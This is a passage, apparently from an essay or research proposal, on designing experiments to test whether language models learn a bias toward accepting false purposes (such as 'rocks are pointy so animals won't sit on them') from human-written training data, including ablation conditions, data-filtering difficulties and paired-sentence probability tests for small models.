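| Nothing | (This copy gives the original strength of the bias) |
| False purposes, such as "rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them" | The model needed direct examples |
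| Psychologists' accounts of people who accept such purposes | The model copied published research |
| An equal number of random sentences | Losing any text weakens the bias |

If the bias remained in every copy, the model might still have put it together from other human text, as the word-order models may have done. Ruling that out would require training data that people did not write, such as the sums Zhu and colleagues used.

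The filtering would be much harder than for word order, because software can find a noun with two modifiers but can't easily tell whether a sentence states a false purpose. "Mosses grip the ground to keep soil in place" could be true or false, depending on how mosses evolved. If the researcher used a language model to sort the sentences, the model's bias would affect which ones it removed.

Small models take little enough compute to train many times, but they probably couldn't follow a disease problem or work out how a blicket machine works. It might be possible to test them on false purposes. Like the word-order models, they would only need to assign probabilities to pairs of short sentences, one giving a purpose and the other a mechanism. The researcher would have to balance the pairs for length and common words, so that a model did not give the purpose a higher probability merely because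 its wording was more familiar.
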